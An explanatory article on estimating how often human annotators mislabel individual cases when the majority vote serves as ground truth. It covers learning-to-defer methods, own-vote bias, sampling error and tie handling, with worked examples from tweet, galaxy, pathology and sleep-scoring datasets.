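# Estimating Human Error on Individual Cases from Several Annotators' Labels, with the Majority Vote as Ground Truth

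## What it means to measure human error case by case

Case-level human error is the probability that a person gives the wrong answer to one particular case, such as a tweet, a medical image or a patient record. Anyone who divides work between people and a machine-learning model needs to estimate it, because a sensible division depends on which cases each is likely to get wrong. The estimate usually has to rely on a few labels per case, and often there is no separate record of the right answer.

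Five people judged whether the tweet "Come on man! Lock'em up!!! #maga" was offensive. Four said no and one said yes. The tweet, slightly reworded so that nobody can trace it, appears in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021), which collected five such judgements on each of 10,753 tweets. About 29% of the tweets split four to one, and another 28% split three to two. How likely is the next person to get this tweet wrong?

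If four of five annotators give a case the same label and one disagrees, the obvious estimate of human error on that case is 20%. This assumes that the four are right and that five people are enough to represent everyone else who might label the case. If the dissenter is right, the estimate from the same votes is 80%.

A *case* is one item to label, here the tweet. An *annotator* is a person who labels cases, and a *panel* is the set of annotators who labelled a given case. The *correct label* is the true answer, where one exists, whether or not anyone knows it. The *reference label* is the answer used to score people and models, and it can be wrong. A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Under 0-1 loss, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0.

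The definition of human error below applies only to cases with a single correct label, because error has no clear meaning on other cases. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used sentences in which shoppers described either a laptop or a jacket they wanted. The sentence "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either product, so it has no single correct label.

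Case-level human error is then

P(h ≠ y | x)

where x is the case as the annotator sees it (the words of the tweet), y is its correct label, and h is the label from a person drawn at random from the pool of possible annotators. The vertical bar means "given". In words: on this case, how probable is it that a randomly drawn person's label differs from the correct one?

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, write P(h | x) for the spread of labels that people would give to a case, and take the human loss on that case to be the expected value of the loss ℓ(h, y) over the spread. Under 0-1 loss this is just the error probability again:

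E[ℓ(h, y) | x] = 1 × P(h ≠ y | x) + 0 × P(h = y | x) = P(h ≠ y | x)

The two differ under other losses, such as one that penalises a missed tumour more than a false alarm. Okati and colleagues also prove that human error cannot be calculated by averaging the pool's answers and then scoring that average. Suppose the correct value is 5, half the pool answers 0 and the other half answers 10. The average answer is correct, but each person incurs a squared loss of 25.

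The error rate measured on a case depends on the annotators as well as on the case. Leonardelli and colleagues had three linguists label some tweets in advance and used the tweets on which all three agreed as test questions. They dropped every worker who scored below 70% on these questions, so an error rate computed from their data describes only the workers who passed.

### Rows and columns

Labels from several people form a grid. As Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?*, each label belongs to both an annotator and a case, and labels can differ systematically between annotators and between cases. The invented grid below shows four tweets labelled by five annotators. O means offensive, N means not offensive, and a cross marks a wrong label.

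| Case | Correct label | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Error along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet 1 | N | N | N | N | N | O ✗ | 20% |
| Tweet 2 | O | O | O | O | O | O | 0% |
| Tweet 3 | O | O | N ✗ | N ✗ | O | N ✗ | 60% |
| Tweet 4 | N | N | N | O ✗ | N | O ✗ | 40% |
| Error down the column | | 0% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 30% overall |

Averaging along a row estimates how often a random member of the pool errs on that case, while averaging down a column gives one person's error rate over many cases. Eva's 75% error rate depends on both Eva and this particular mix of tweets. It would be a poor guide to tweet 2, which she and everyone else got right.

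Real rows can lie a long way from the overall average. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, report on courses for 751 pathologists, who estimated what share of the tumour cells on a slide carried a protein called PD-L1. A share of 50% or more bears on which treatment a patient should get first. Three experts had scored each slide separately and then agreed on a reference score. Over 16,214 readings, the pathologists landed on the wrong side of the 50% line, by that reference, 12.7% of the time. On one slide, case 57, the figure was 48.2%. (The organisers had picked many slides close to the cutoffs, so neither number is a rate for everyday practice.)

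Error may also vary more between cases than between people. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. In their fitted model, the typical chance of departing from the consensus label is about 18%. It rises to about 32% on a pair one standard deviation harder than average, but only to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. Four annotators are too few to estimate precisely how much people vary. Because the reference label was an inferred consensus and may be wrong, these are rates of *apparent error*, meaning disagreement with that label.

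### What one label cannot reveal

The cross under Eva's name on tweet 1 records a single outcome, not her chance of error on that tweet. Write q for the probability that Eva mislabels it. Her one wrong label is consistent with q = 1, where she would call the tweet offensive every time, and with q = 0.1, where she would usually label it correctly but misread it this time at the end of a long day. Chew and colleagues index each label by annotator, case and trial. They then split error into the difficulty of the case, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing lapses that differ from one trial to the next. With only one trial per person per case, nobody can distinguish a lapse from a settled view specific to that person and that case.

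Lapses are common enough to matter. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar et al., 2023) had 16 people label 50 tweets from the Leonardelli data twice, two weeks apart. On average, they repeated their first answer only 74.4% of the time. The study deliberately used tweets that had split earlier panels, so answers on ordinary tweets would presumably be steadier. Trained specialists also change their answers, though less often. When the pathologists in the PD-L1 courses rescored 15 slides under new identifiers on a second day, 8.6% of the readings crossed the 50% line.

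A rough calculation turns the tweet figure into a probability. Suppose every person has the same chance r of giving the less usual of their two possible answers, and that their answers on the two occasions are independent. The answers then match with probability r² + (1 − r)², and setting this equal to 0.744 gives r ≈ 0.15. This r measures inconsistency, while the probability of error also depends on whether the person's usual answer is correct. The person errs 15% of the time if it is correct and 85% of the time if it isn't.

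Estimating Eva's own error probability on tweet 1 from one label requires an assumption that lets us use information from other cells of the grid. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many unknowns there are without one. If every person may have a different pattern of mistakes on every case, a dataset with n cases, r labels per case and C possible labels has at least r × n × C × C quantities to estimate. For the 10,753 tweets, that is 215,060 quantities from 53,765 labels. Because probabilities must sum to one, only half of those quantities are unknown, but that still leaves two unknowns per label. The paper addresses this by assuming that similar annotators make similar mistakes. The older and simpler assumption is that each annotator has one table of error rates, a confusion matrix, that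 applies to all cases.

Some evidence suggests that people and cases interact in ways the simpler assumption misses. In one dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, containing 262 people's ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. No annotator trait, including age, had a clear effect by itself. The ratings measure offensiveness, not error, but a person whose judgement shifts with a comment's vocabulary is unlikely to have a single error rate for all comments.

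The row average, which is the share of a case's labels that are wrong, avoids this difficulty. If the panel is drawn at random from the pool and the correct label is known, each label has probability P(h ≠ y | x) of being wrong, whatever mix of ignorance, habit and fatigue causes the errors. The row average therefore equals that probability on average, even with one label per person. It is also the quantity that matters when deciding whether to give a case to whoever is on duty.

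### Why an average error rate is not enough

Suppose a model and a pool of people share two cases, with these error probabilities:

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5% | 30% |
| Case B | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 22.5% | 20% |

Somebody who knew only the averages would give both cases to people and accept an error rate of 20%. Giving A to the model and B to a person lowers it to 7.5%. The averages don't show whether dividing the cases would help. If the model's error were 22.5% on each case and people's were 20% on each, the bottom row of the table would be the same, but no division could bring the error rate below 20%.

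*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in retinal photographs used to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. The algorithm made errors on about 4% of the images and doctors on about 5.5%, but the doctors had the lower error probability on about 5% of the images. Dividing the images between doctors and algorithm cut the error to roughly 3.5%, lower than with full automation. Part of that gain came instead from second opinions, which doctors could give on the remaining images because the algorithm handled the easy ones.

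More recent models have not made the point obsolete. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of unassisted people with two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The committees were less accurate overall than either model. Even so, on seven of eight datasets they corrected more of the errors of Sonnet, the better model, than Gemini did. The useful cases can be scarce, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts cases by whether the model was right and whether the majority of people was right, and on some datasets finds only 5 to 14 cases where the people were right and the model wrong. An overall error rate gives no help in finding those few. (A majority's error is also a different quantity from the error of one person drawn from the pool, and a system that consults one person per case needs the latter.)

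### Two unknowns, one set of votes

Real data often lack the column of correct labels that the invented grid had. Without it, we have to use the same votes to estimate both a case's correct label y and the probability that people get it wrong.

The votes on a tweet cannot by themselves show how often people mislabel it. Suppose there are only two labels, "offensive" and "not offensive". If the tweet is not offensive and people err with probability e, each person says "offensive" with probability e. If the tweet is offensive and people err with probability 1 − e, each person also says "offensive" with probability e. Any given split of the votes therefore has the same probability in both cases, so it can't favour one over the other. A thousand more votes from the same pool would give a very precise estimate of the proportion of people who say "offensive", but would not show whether those people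 are right.

Papenmeier and colleagues note that majority vote is the most common way to choose a reference label when annotators disagree. Okati and colleagues apply it to 24,783 tweets with three to five labels each. They use the label with the most votes as y and each label's share of the votes as P(h | x). Human error on a case is then the share of votes for any other label than y.

Scoring annotators against the majority vote works well enough when the majority is right. When it is wrong, the annotators who made the mistake count as correct and the others count as wrong. In the grid, the majority label on tweet 3 is N, but the correct label is O. The error on that tweet falls from 60% to 40% when scored against the majority label. Ana and Dan, who made no mistakes, each get an error rate of 25%, while Ben, who made one, gets 0%. With two labels, the measured error on a case can never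 exceed one half, because the dissenters are always the smaller group. The method therefore cannot detect the cases that most people get wrong, which are the ones where it would be most useful to know that a person should not decide.

The choice of reference affects the estimate of human error more when the annotators' split is more lopsided. On case 57 of the PD-L1 slides, the three experts agreed on a score of 60%, and the pathologists' average was 44.6%. The estimated error is 48.2% if the experts put the slide on the correct side of the cutoff and 51.8% if they did not. The estimate barely changes, although a completely different group of pathologists is counted as wrong. For the tweet with the four-to-one split, the estimate is 20% if the majority is right and 80% if it is wrong.

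The votes alone don't determine which label is correct. Raghu and colleagues used images for which several doctors had discussed the diagnosis and agreed on a single grade. They measured human error on each image as the share of individual doctors' grades that differed from the agreed grade. Without such a discussion, the analyst must assume something about the annotators, usually that more of them are right than wrong on each case.

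## Estimating human error from the share of dissenting votes

Okati and colleagues use the same votes for both unknowns, taking the most frequent label as y and the vote shares as P(h | x). Under 0-1 loss, the estimated human error is then the share of annotators who dissented, which is 0.2 for a four-to-one split and 0.4 for a three-to-two split.

The paper's experiments on real data use a logarithmic loss instead, also known as cross-entropy. It scores a forecast by −log p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the two losses compare as follows:

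| Split of the panel | Share for the majority label | Human loss, 0-1 | Human loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

A person who answers "offensive" states no probability, so the logarithmic loss doesn't really apply to a single answer. Okati and colleagues apply it to the panel as a whole, as if one forecaster had given the majority label a probability of 0.8. The resulting loss is −ln(1 − e), where e is the dissenting share. It ranks cases in the same order as e, but it grows faster and is no longer the average loss of individual people.

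When a panel is unanimous, the labels nobody chose have a share of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The paper therefore shifts the shares by a small amount ε, which leaves a unanimous case with a human loss of about ε.

### Why the estimate has a ceiling

With k possible labels, the most popular one must have at least 1/k of the votes, so the estimated error, which is the share of dissenting votes, can be at most 1 − 1/k. This limit is one half with two labels and two thirds with three. The corresponding limits for the logarithmic loss are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

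The majority label always has the fewest dissenters, so the estimate is never higher than the share of the panel that is actually wrong. It is too low whenever the correct label has fewer votes than the majority label. With two labels and a very large panel, a tweet that 70% of people label incorrectly has an estimated error of 30%.

Small panels restrict the estimate further. The tweets come from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), for which crowd workers labelled each one as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Okati and colleagues report three to five labels per tweet, but according to *HateCheck* (2020), which used the same data, 92% of the tweets had exactly three annotators and the rest had between four and nine. Davidson and colleagues assigned no label where there was no majority, so a three-person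 panel in the labelled data split either 3–0 or 2–1. The estimated human error is therefore either 0 or 1/3 for about nine tweets in ten, although three matching votes are far too few to show that the true error is 0.

The published counts are enough to roughly calculate the method's estimates for these tweets. About 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% unanimously. The figures were 76% and 53% for offensive tweets, and 16.6% and 11.8% for tweets that were neither. If every panel had three members, the estimated human error would average about 25% on tweets with the majority label "hate speech", about 10% on each of the other two kinds, and about 11% over the whole collection.

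These rates depend on how finely the labels divide the cases. *HateCheck* merged "offensive" and "neither" into a single non-hateful label. If a tweet has two votes for "offensive" and one for "neither", the same three votes give an estimated error of 1/3 under the original labels and 0 under the merged ones.

The majority seems to have been wrong on some tweets. Davidson and colleagues looked at tweets on which their classifier disagreed with the crowd, and suspected that workers had skimmed some of them. The majority labeled one joke about curiosity "hate speech", perhaps because they took "curiosity" for a person. If the joke had three annotators and was not hateful, at least two of them were wrong. The true error was then at least 2/3, while the share of dissenting votes gives an estimate of at most 1/3.

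Larger panels do not fix this, as the galaxies in the second dataset show. Volunteers sorted images of galaxies by shape, mainly into spirals and smooth "early-type" galaxies (ellipticals). *Galaxy Zoo* (2008), which Okati and colleagues cite for these data, reports that volunteers tended to label faint galaxies early-type, presumably because the images showed too little detail. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) adds that people agree strongly on such images even though many of the galaxies are probably spirals whose arms the survey could not resolve. If 90% of volunteers call a distant spiral early-type, the dissenting share is 10% and the true error is 90%. About 6% of galaxies were in groups of similar size and luminosity where correcting for this bias changed more than half of the labels set by simple majority vote.

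The galaxy shares that Okati and colleagues used may already include such a correction. Their images come from a public competition. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) explains that the organisers gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority and adjusted the vote fractions for the galaxy's apparent size and brightness. They also removed the identifiers that would have linked each image to the original catalogue, so the shares were probably these processed fractions rather than raw counts. The adjustment for size and brightness should bring the majority label closer to the truth, but giving less weight to volunteers who often disagree with the majority makes human error look smaller.

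### The rule for deferring a case

Okati and colleagues use the estimate to decide who should handle each case. They prove that, for any fixed model, the best policy is to defer a case to a person when

(expected model loss) − (expected human loss) > t

where t is a threshold of zero or more. The threshold depends on b, the largest fraction of cases that people have time for. If people can take every case, t is zero and each case goes to whichever of the two has the lower expected loss. If their time is limited, t rises until the deferred cases fit within b.

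The proof uses the fact that the total loss is a sum over cases. Who handles one case has no effect on the loss from another, so the best use of limited human time is to defer the cases where a person reduces the loss most. A case is worth deferring only if this reduction exceeds the threshold.

Suppose five people label each of five invented tweets, and a model picks a label for each tweet at random according to its output probabilities. The model's chance of error on a tweet is then one minus the probability it assigns to the majority label.

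| Tweet | Votes | Human error | Model error | Saving, 0-1 loss | Saving, logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5–0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| B | 4–1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| C | 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| D | 4–1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| E | 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.46 |

On these tweets, the model alone would have an error rate of 31%, and people alone 24%. With no limit on human time, people take A, B and C, and the error rate falls to 15%. If people can take only two of the five tweets, the rule under 0-1 loss assigns them A and B for any threshold from 0.20 to just below 0.25, and the error rate is 19%.

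Under the logarithmic loss, the rule picks A and C instead, and the error rate is 20%. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this version of the rule compares P(h = y | x) with the model's probability for y by dividing rather than subtracting. The cases that a person handles better than the model are the same under both losses, but the choice of which to send to a person can differ when human time is limited.

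All of these figures use the majority label as ground truth. When the majority is wrong and the model is right, the rule counts the model's answer as an error and tends to assign the case to people.

In the logarithmic version, the human loss for a unanimous panel is about ε, while a model that gives y a probability of 0.97 has a loss of about 0.03. If ε is smaller than the model's loss and people have unlimited time, the rule defers the case to them, even if the model is good by ordinary standards. If every panel had three members, about two thirds of the tweets had unanimous labels.

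### Training the model and handling new cases

A model that will never see certain cases in use has no reason to do well on them. Okati and colleagues therefore train the model and the deferral rule together. Training starts with the model responsible for everything and then repeats the following steps on small batches of cases:

1. Calculate the current model's loss minus the human loss on each case.
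2. Sort the cases by this difference and keep those with the lowest values.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the cases it kept, ignoring the others.

If b is 0.4 and a batch contains 100 cases, the model keeps at least 60, and more if it has the lower loss on more than 60. Over successive rounds, it becomes more accurate on the cases it keeps and much worse on those it leaves to people.

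The paper proves that each round lowers the combined loss of the model and people if the loss function is smooth enough and the adjustments are small enough. For convex losses, it also bounds how far the final result can be from the best possible one. This bound is proportional to 1/(1 − b)², so it is 25 times looser at b = 0.8 than at b = 0. The neural networks in the experiments do not satisfy the bound's convexity condition. In practice, the algorithm uses losses calculated from the votes, so it can steadily reduce disagreement with the majority label without reducing the true error by the same amount.

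The rule needs both y and the human loss, and neither is known for a new tweet. After training the main model, Okati and colleagues therefore fit a second model to predict, from the case alone, whether the rule would defer it. They train this second model on the rule's decisions for the labelled cases. A new case goes to a person if the second model's output is above a cutoff, which they choose by trying different values on held-out data.

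At this stage nobody estimates the human error on the new case. The votes affect the decision only through the second model's training examples, so an error in the vote-share estimate can carry over to similar new cases. For example, if all the annotators agree on two tweets that careful readers would find hard, the second model learns that tweets of that kind are safe to give to people.

### The experiments

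The first experiment uses no votes. Okati and colleagues generated 72 points with a single input x between −3 and 3. The correct output followed a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches of that range and a steep one on the other two. The model could represent only one S-shaped curve, so it could not fit all the points. The simulated people gave the correct output plus random noise whose variance was between 0.001 and 0.008, depending on the stretch.

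| Model | Deferral rule | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to handle every case | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained to handle every case | Best rule for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained for deferral | Best rule for the other model | 0.0031 |
| Trained for deferral | Best rule for this model | 0.0009 |

People working alone would have an expected loss of about 0.0038, the average of the four noise variances. Deferral alone brought the loss below that of either the model or people alone, and training the model for deferral then more than halved that loss. A model trained this way can be inaccurate on the cases meant for people, so it does badly if the deferral rule sends it those cases. In the third row, it did worse than the ordinary model with a suitable rule. These results support the deferral method, but they are no evidence for estimating human error from votes, because the simulation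 supplied the correct outputs and the size of the human errors.

The two experiments on real data do use the vote-share estimate. One used the 24,783 tweets, and the other used 10,000 galaxy images, each with more than 30 labels, which the authors drew at random from 61,577 to keep the computation manageable. They trained on 60% of the cases, used 20% to tune the method, and tested on the remaining 20%. They compared it with four alternatives:

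- *Score-based triage* trains an ordinary model and defers the cases on which it is least confident, ignoring human error.
- *Confidence-based triage* compares the model's confidence with one overall figure for human accuracy.
- *Surrogate-based triage* treats "defer" as one more label that the model can learn to choose.
- *Full automation triage* trains the model on every case, then adds a learned deferral policy.

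On both datasets, the new method had the lowest test error of any method at any of the deferral limits the authors tried. It reached that error with a limit of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. Each limit is an upper bound on the share of cases that people handled, so the actual share may have been lower.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of case-level human error. Full automation triage also learns from case-level human losses, so its lower performance suggests that training the model for deferral helps. Confidence-based triage is the natural test of whether a single average would have been enough, but it also chooses cases differently at test time. None of the four alternatives replaces the case-level estimates with an average while keeping everything else the same.

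With no limit on deferral, the learned policy deferred almost all the tweets to people. Okati and colleagues interpret this to mean that people were more accurate than the model on every kind of tweet. But the method assigns zero human error to unanimous panels, which could produce a similar result, particularly with three votes per tweet. On the galaxy images, which had much larger panels, the policy left some to the model even when it could have deferred them all.

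### The same votes as test answers

Whenever the policy deferred a tweet or galaxy in the test, Okati and colleagues drew a human answer at random from the vote shares for that case, instead of collecting a new label, and scored it against the majority label. The drawn answer was therefore wrong one time in three for a tweet with a 2–1 split and never wrong for a unanimous tweet.

The same votes determined the reference label, the estimate of human error and the human answers in the test, so the measured human error had to match the estimate, apart from chance variation in the draws. If people had handled every tweet, their test error would have been near the 11% calculated earlier, whatever their true accuracy. The test can show whether the policy picks out cases on which people tend to agree, but not whether the answer they agree on is wrong.

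A later comparison, *Who Should Predict?* (2023), tested the method of Okati and colleagues without vote shares. It kept the consensus label as the reference for the tweets but used one randomly chosen annotator's answer per tweet as the human answer. With a 4–1 split, the human error is then recorded as 0 four times in five and as 1 otherwise, instead of 0.2. The method had the lowest accuracy of the seven compared, at 90.6%. The best, at 92.6%, deferred whenever the model's confidence was low, without estimating human error. *Who Should Predict?* attributes the weak result to the missing probabilities and notes that the method was not designed for this setting. Even without vote shares, the method tied for first place on one of the chest X-ray tasks.

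Few datasets can supply those shares. Okati and colleagues say they chose the tweets and galaxies because they found hardly any other public datasets with both several human labels per case and many cases. An earlier paper from the same group, *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020), had only one expert's score for each of its retinal images, so it simulated the variation between people by drawing scores from a distribution centred on the expert's score. It deliberately set human accuracy at different levels for different datasets, and the human error rates of 14% to 20% resulted from those settings. Even three real votes per tweet are an improvement, because the disagreement comes from people.

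More recent work often uses CIFAR-10H, which contains human labels for 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports about 51 labels per image from 2,571 crowd workers, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. Drawing human answers from existing labels remains common. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) samples from the responses recorded for each image. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides the annotations into three groups and treats a random draw from each as one expert's answer.

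Unlike the tweet annotations, the human answers in CIFAR-10H are entirely separate from the labels used for scoring, as *Who Should Predict?* notes. If 40 of 51 people call a cat a dog, the estimated error on that photograph is 78%, while the share of dissenting votes would be 22%.

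## Errors in the estimate when only a few people have voted

When 51 people have labelled a photograph, the share of wrong labels is a fairly precise estimate of human error on it. With only three or five votes, the estimate can be off because the people who voted may have done better or worse than the whole pool would, which is *sampling error*. If the majority of those same votes also serves as the reference label, each annotator helps choose the label they are scored against. This *own-vote bias* makes people look more accurate than they are. Averaging over many cases tends to cancel out sampling error, but it doesn't remove own-vote bias, which never raises the error estimate.

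### Sampling error

Suppose that we know the correct label, and that each of m annotators independently has probability q of getting the case wrong. The number of wrong votes then follows a binomial distribution, and the share of wrong votes has a standard error (its typical distance from q) of

√(q(1 − q) / m)

If the true human error on a case is 0.3, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.20 with five votes and 0.08 with 30. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

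Five votes can only produce shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so the estimate can never equal 0.3. It is 0 about 17% of the time, 0.2 about 36%, 0.4 about 31%, and 0.6 or more in the remaining 16%.

If three independent annotators are each right with probability 0.7, they are all right with probability 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.027, so they are unanimous 37% of the time. When they are unanimous, using the majority label as the reference gives an estimated human error of zero. Substituting this estimate for q makes the standard error zero too, so the standard error doesn't reflect the uncertainty. Even if all three are right, this is weak evidence of a low error probability, because three people with an error probability of 0.63 would still all be right 5% of the time.

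In sleep research, trained scorers assign a sleep stage to every 30-second stretch of an overnight recording. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* compared panels of two to 12 scorers and found that the share of stretches with full agreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size. In one dataset, 12 scorers all agreed on only 32% of stretches. By that relationship, three scorers would all agree on about 64%, so at least one of the 12 would disagree on about half of the stretches that looked free of error with three.

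Freeman, Izbicki and colleagues (2013) used the binomial model to simulate small panels in *New Image Statistics for Detecting Disturbed Galaxy Morphologies at High Redshift*. Forty-two people had voted on whether each of 185 galaxies was merging or otherwise irregular. Treating each vote share as the true probability, the researchers simulated votes for panels of various sizes and trained a classifier on them. Its error rate fell sharply up to about 10 votes per galaxy, and little or not at all after that. They attribute the poor results with fewer votes to imprecise shares and to the small number of values a share can take. Ten votes may be enough to train a classifier, which learns from many galaxies at once, but for a single case with a true error of 0.3, an estimate from ten votes has a standard error of 0.14.

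### How an annotator's own vote hides mistakes

If three independent annotators choose between two labels and each is right 70% of the time, an annotator dissents from the majority only when the other two agree with each other and not with her. This happens when she is wrong and they are both right (0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147), or when she is right and they are both wrong (0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063). Her expected dissent rate is therefore 0.21, although her true error rate is 0.30. In the 42% of cases where the other two disagree, her vote decides the majority, so she counts as correct whichever label she chose.

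With five votes, a four-to-one split occurs 38.9% of the time and a three-to-two split 44.1% of the time, so the expected dissent is 0.389 × 0.2 + 0.441 × 0.4 ≈ 0.254. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| True error | 3 votes | 5 votes | 30 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.254 | 0.299 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.428 |

The bias almost vanishes on easy cases and is stubborn on those that divide the pool. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove a general version of this. They average the smaller vote share over many cases to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. On average, this estimate is never too high. If q is the probability that a random vote goes to a given label, the shortfall on a case is at most

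q(1 − q) / (m × |2q − 1|)

and also at most √(π/2m). It therefore shrinks like 1/m where the pool clearly favours one label, but may shrink only like 1/√m where opinion is almost evenly divided. For a two-label version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 50 votes each, their bound on the average bias is 0.00276. An earlier bound had allowed 0.557, which is more than the smaller share can ever be. (Even without this shortfall, the smaller share understates human error where most of the pool is wrong.)

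The earlier bound comes from *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022), which also explains why the estimate is too low on average. The estimate takes the smaller of the two vote shares, so when chance pushes the share of wrong votes above one half, it uses the share of correct votes instead. If a separate source shows which label the pool favours, we can use the share of votes for the other label, even when it exceeds one half. In the example with three annotators, two wrong votes then count as 2/3 instead of 1/3, and three wrong votes count as 1 instead of 0, which brings the average back up to 0.30. Ishida and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased, even with one vote per case.

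Without such a source, a single vote is useless for estimating error, because it always agrees with itself. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022), a method for scoring labels and annotators, therefore leaves out cases with only one vote when it computes how often an annotator agrees with the consensus. This removes only the worst of the bias. When a case has two votes and they disagree, any tie-break counts one of them as right, so annotators who err 30% of the time again appear to err 21% of the time.

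Some benchmarks have this bias in their measurements of human performance. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) and Okati and colleagues both draw human answers at random from the votes on an image and score them against the majority of those same votes.

### Scoring each annotator against the others

The usual remedy is to leave out the annotator's own vote and use the majority of the others as the reference. Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2017), in *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy*, calculated accuracy both ways for six people who had scored 70 overnight recordings. The scorers averaged 81.3% against a consensus that included their own votes and 76.0% against a consensus of the other five. Including a scorer's own vote raised their accuracy by 5.1 to 5.7 percentage points and did not change the ranking of the six.

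Stephansen and colleagues call the lower figure unbiased, and *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging* uses the same word for a consensus of the remaining scorers. Excluding the annotator's own vote removes the bias it causes, but the resulting estimate usually errs in the opposite direction because the other annotators make mistakes too.

The size of this effect is easiest to see with a reference panel that is entirely separate from the people it judges. *CheXpert* (2019), a collection of chest X-rays, used the majority of five radiologists as the reference on 500 studies and tested three other radiologists against it. Suppose that everyone in such a design errs independently 30% of the time and that there are two labels. The majority of five is then wrong 16.3% of the time. A tested person disagrees with it by being wrong when it is right, or right when it is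 wrong:

0.3 × 0.837 + 0.7 × 0.163 ≈ 0.365

A smaller reference panel makes more mistakes, so the apparent error rises to 0.386 against a panel of three and to 0.42 against one person. *CheXNet* (2017) used single labels as the reference, scoring each of four radiologists separately against every other label on the image, including one from the CheXNet model.

For annotators with a true error of 0.30, the two ways of scoring compare as follows if a coin toss settles any tie:

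| Votes per case | Own vote included | Own vote held out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.254 | 0.386 |
| 30 | 0.299 | 0.305 |

If annotators make mistakes independently, the true error rate lies between the two figures, so it is worth reporting both. But if a whole panel misreads the same joke as hate speech, both methods give an error of zero. Sleep scorers mostly confuse the same few pairs of neighbouring stages, so the true error rate of the six scorers could fall outside the range of 18.7% to 24.0%.

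The reference panel also affects a model's score. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) kept the texts and the models' labels fixed and changed only the reference, from individual coders to the majority of three. Agreement between models and people rose by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A study therefore gives the model a slight advantage if it scores the model against a full panel but each person against a panel with one member missing.

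Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Dreem Open Datasets* by using four votes for everyone. They scored each of five sleep scorers against the other four, and their model against the four who agreed best with the other scorers. On the recordings of healthy sleepers, this excluded scorer 4 from the model's reference, but scorer 4's votes still counted in the reference for each of the other scorers. The model scored 89.9% and the average scorer 86.8% on a measure that combines missed stages with false alarms, and some of that gap may come from the model's cleaner reference. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well automatic methods judge chatbot answers, avoids this problem. It collects four human judgements per item, then compares the automatic method with the most common answer in every possible group of three, and each person with the remaining three.

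### Ties

With two labels and an odd number of votes, holding out an annotator's own vote can change their score only when the remaining votes tie. In a three-to-two split, each of the two dissenters is compared with a three-to-one majority and counts as wrong, as they would if their vote were included. Each of the other three is compared with a two-to-two tie. If a coin toss settles these ties, the estimated error on the case is (2 + 1.5)/5 = 0.7. If ties go in the annotator's favour, it is 0.4, the same as without holding out votes. If the analyst discards ties, only the two dissenters remain and the estimate is 1. Held-out scoring is reasonable for estimating an annotator's average error over many cases, but it gives a poor estimate of error on one case.

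Some studies settle ties with a fixed default, which treats the two labels unequally. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) compared each of five CheXpert radiologists with the other four and counted a finding as present only if at least three of those four reported it. If three of the five report a finding, each of those three is compared with a two-to-two tie, which counts as "absent", and each of the other two is compared with a three-to-one majority for "present", so all five are counted as wrong. If only two report it, only those two are counted as wrong. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image collections, similarly counts a tie as "no error" when it leaves out one of three experts to test how much its results depend on that person.

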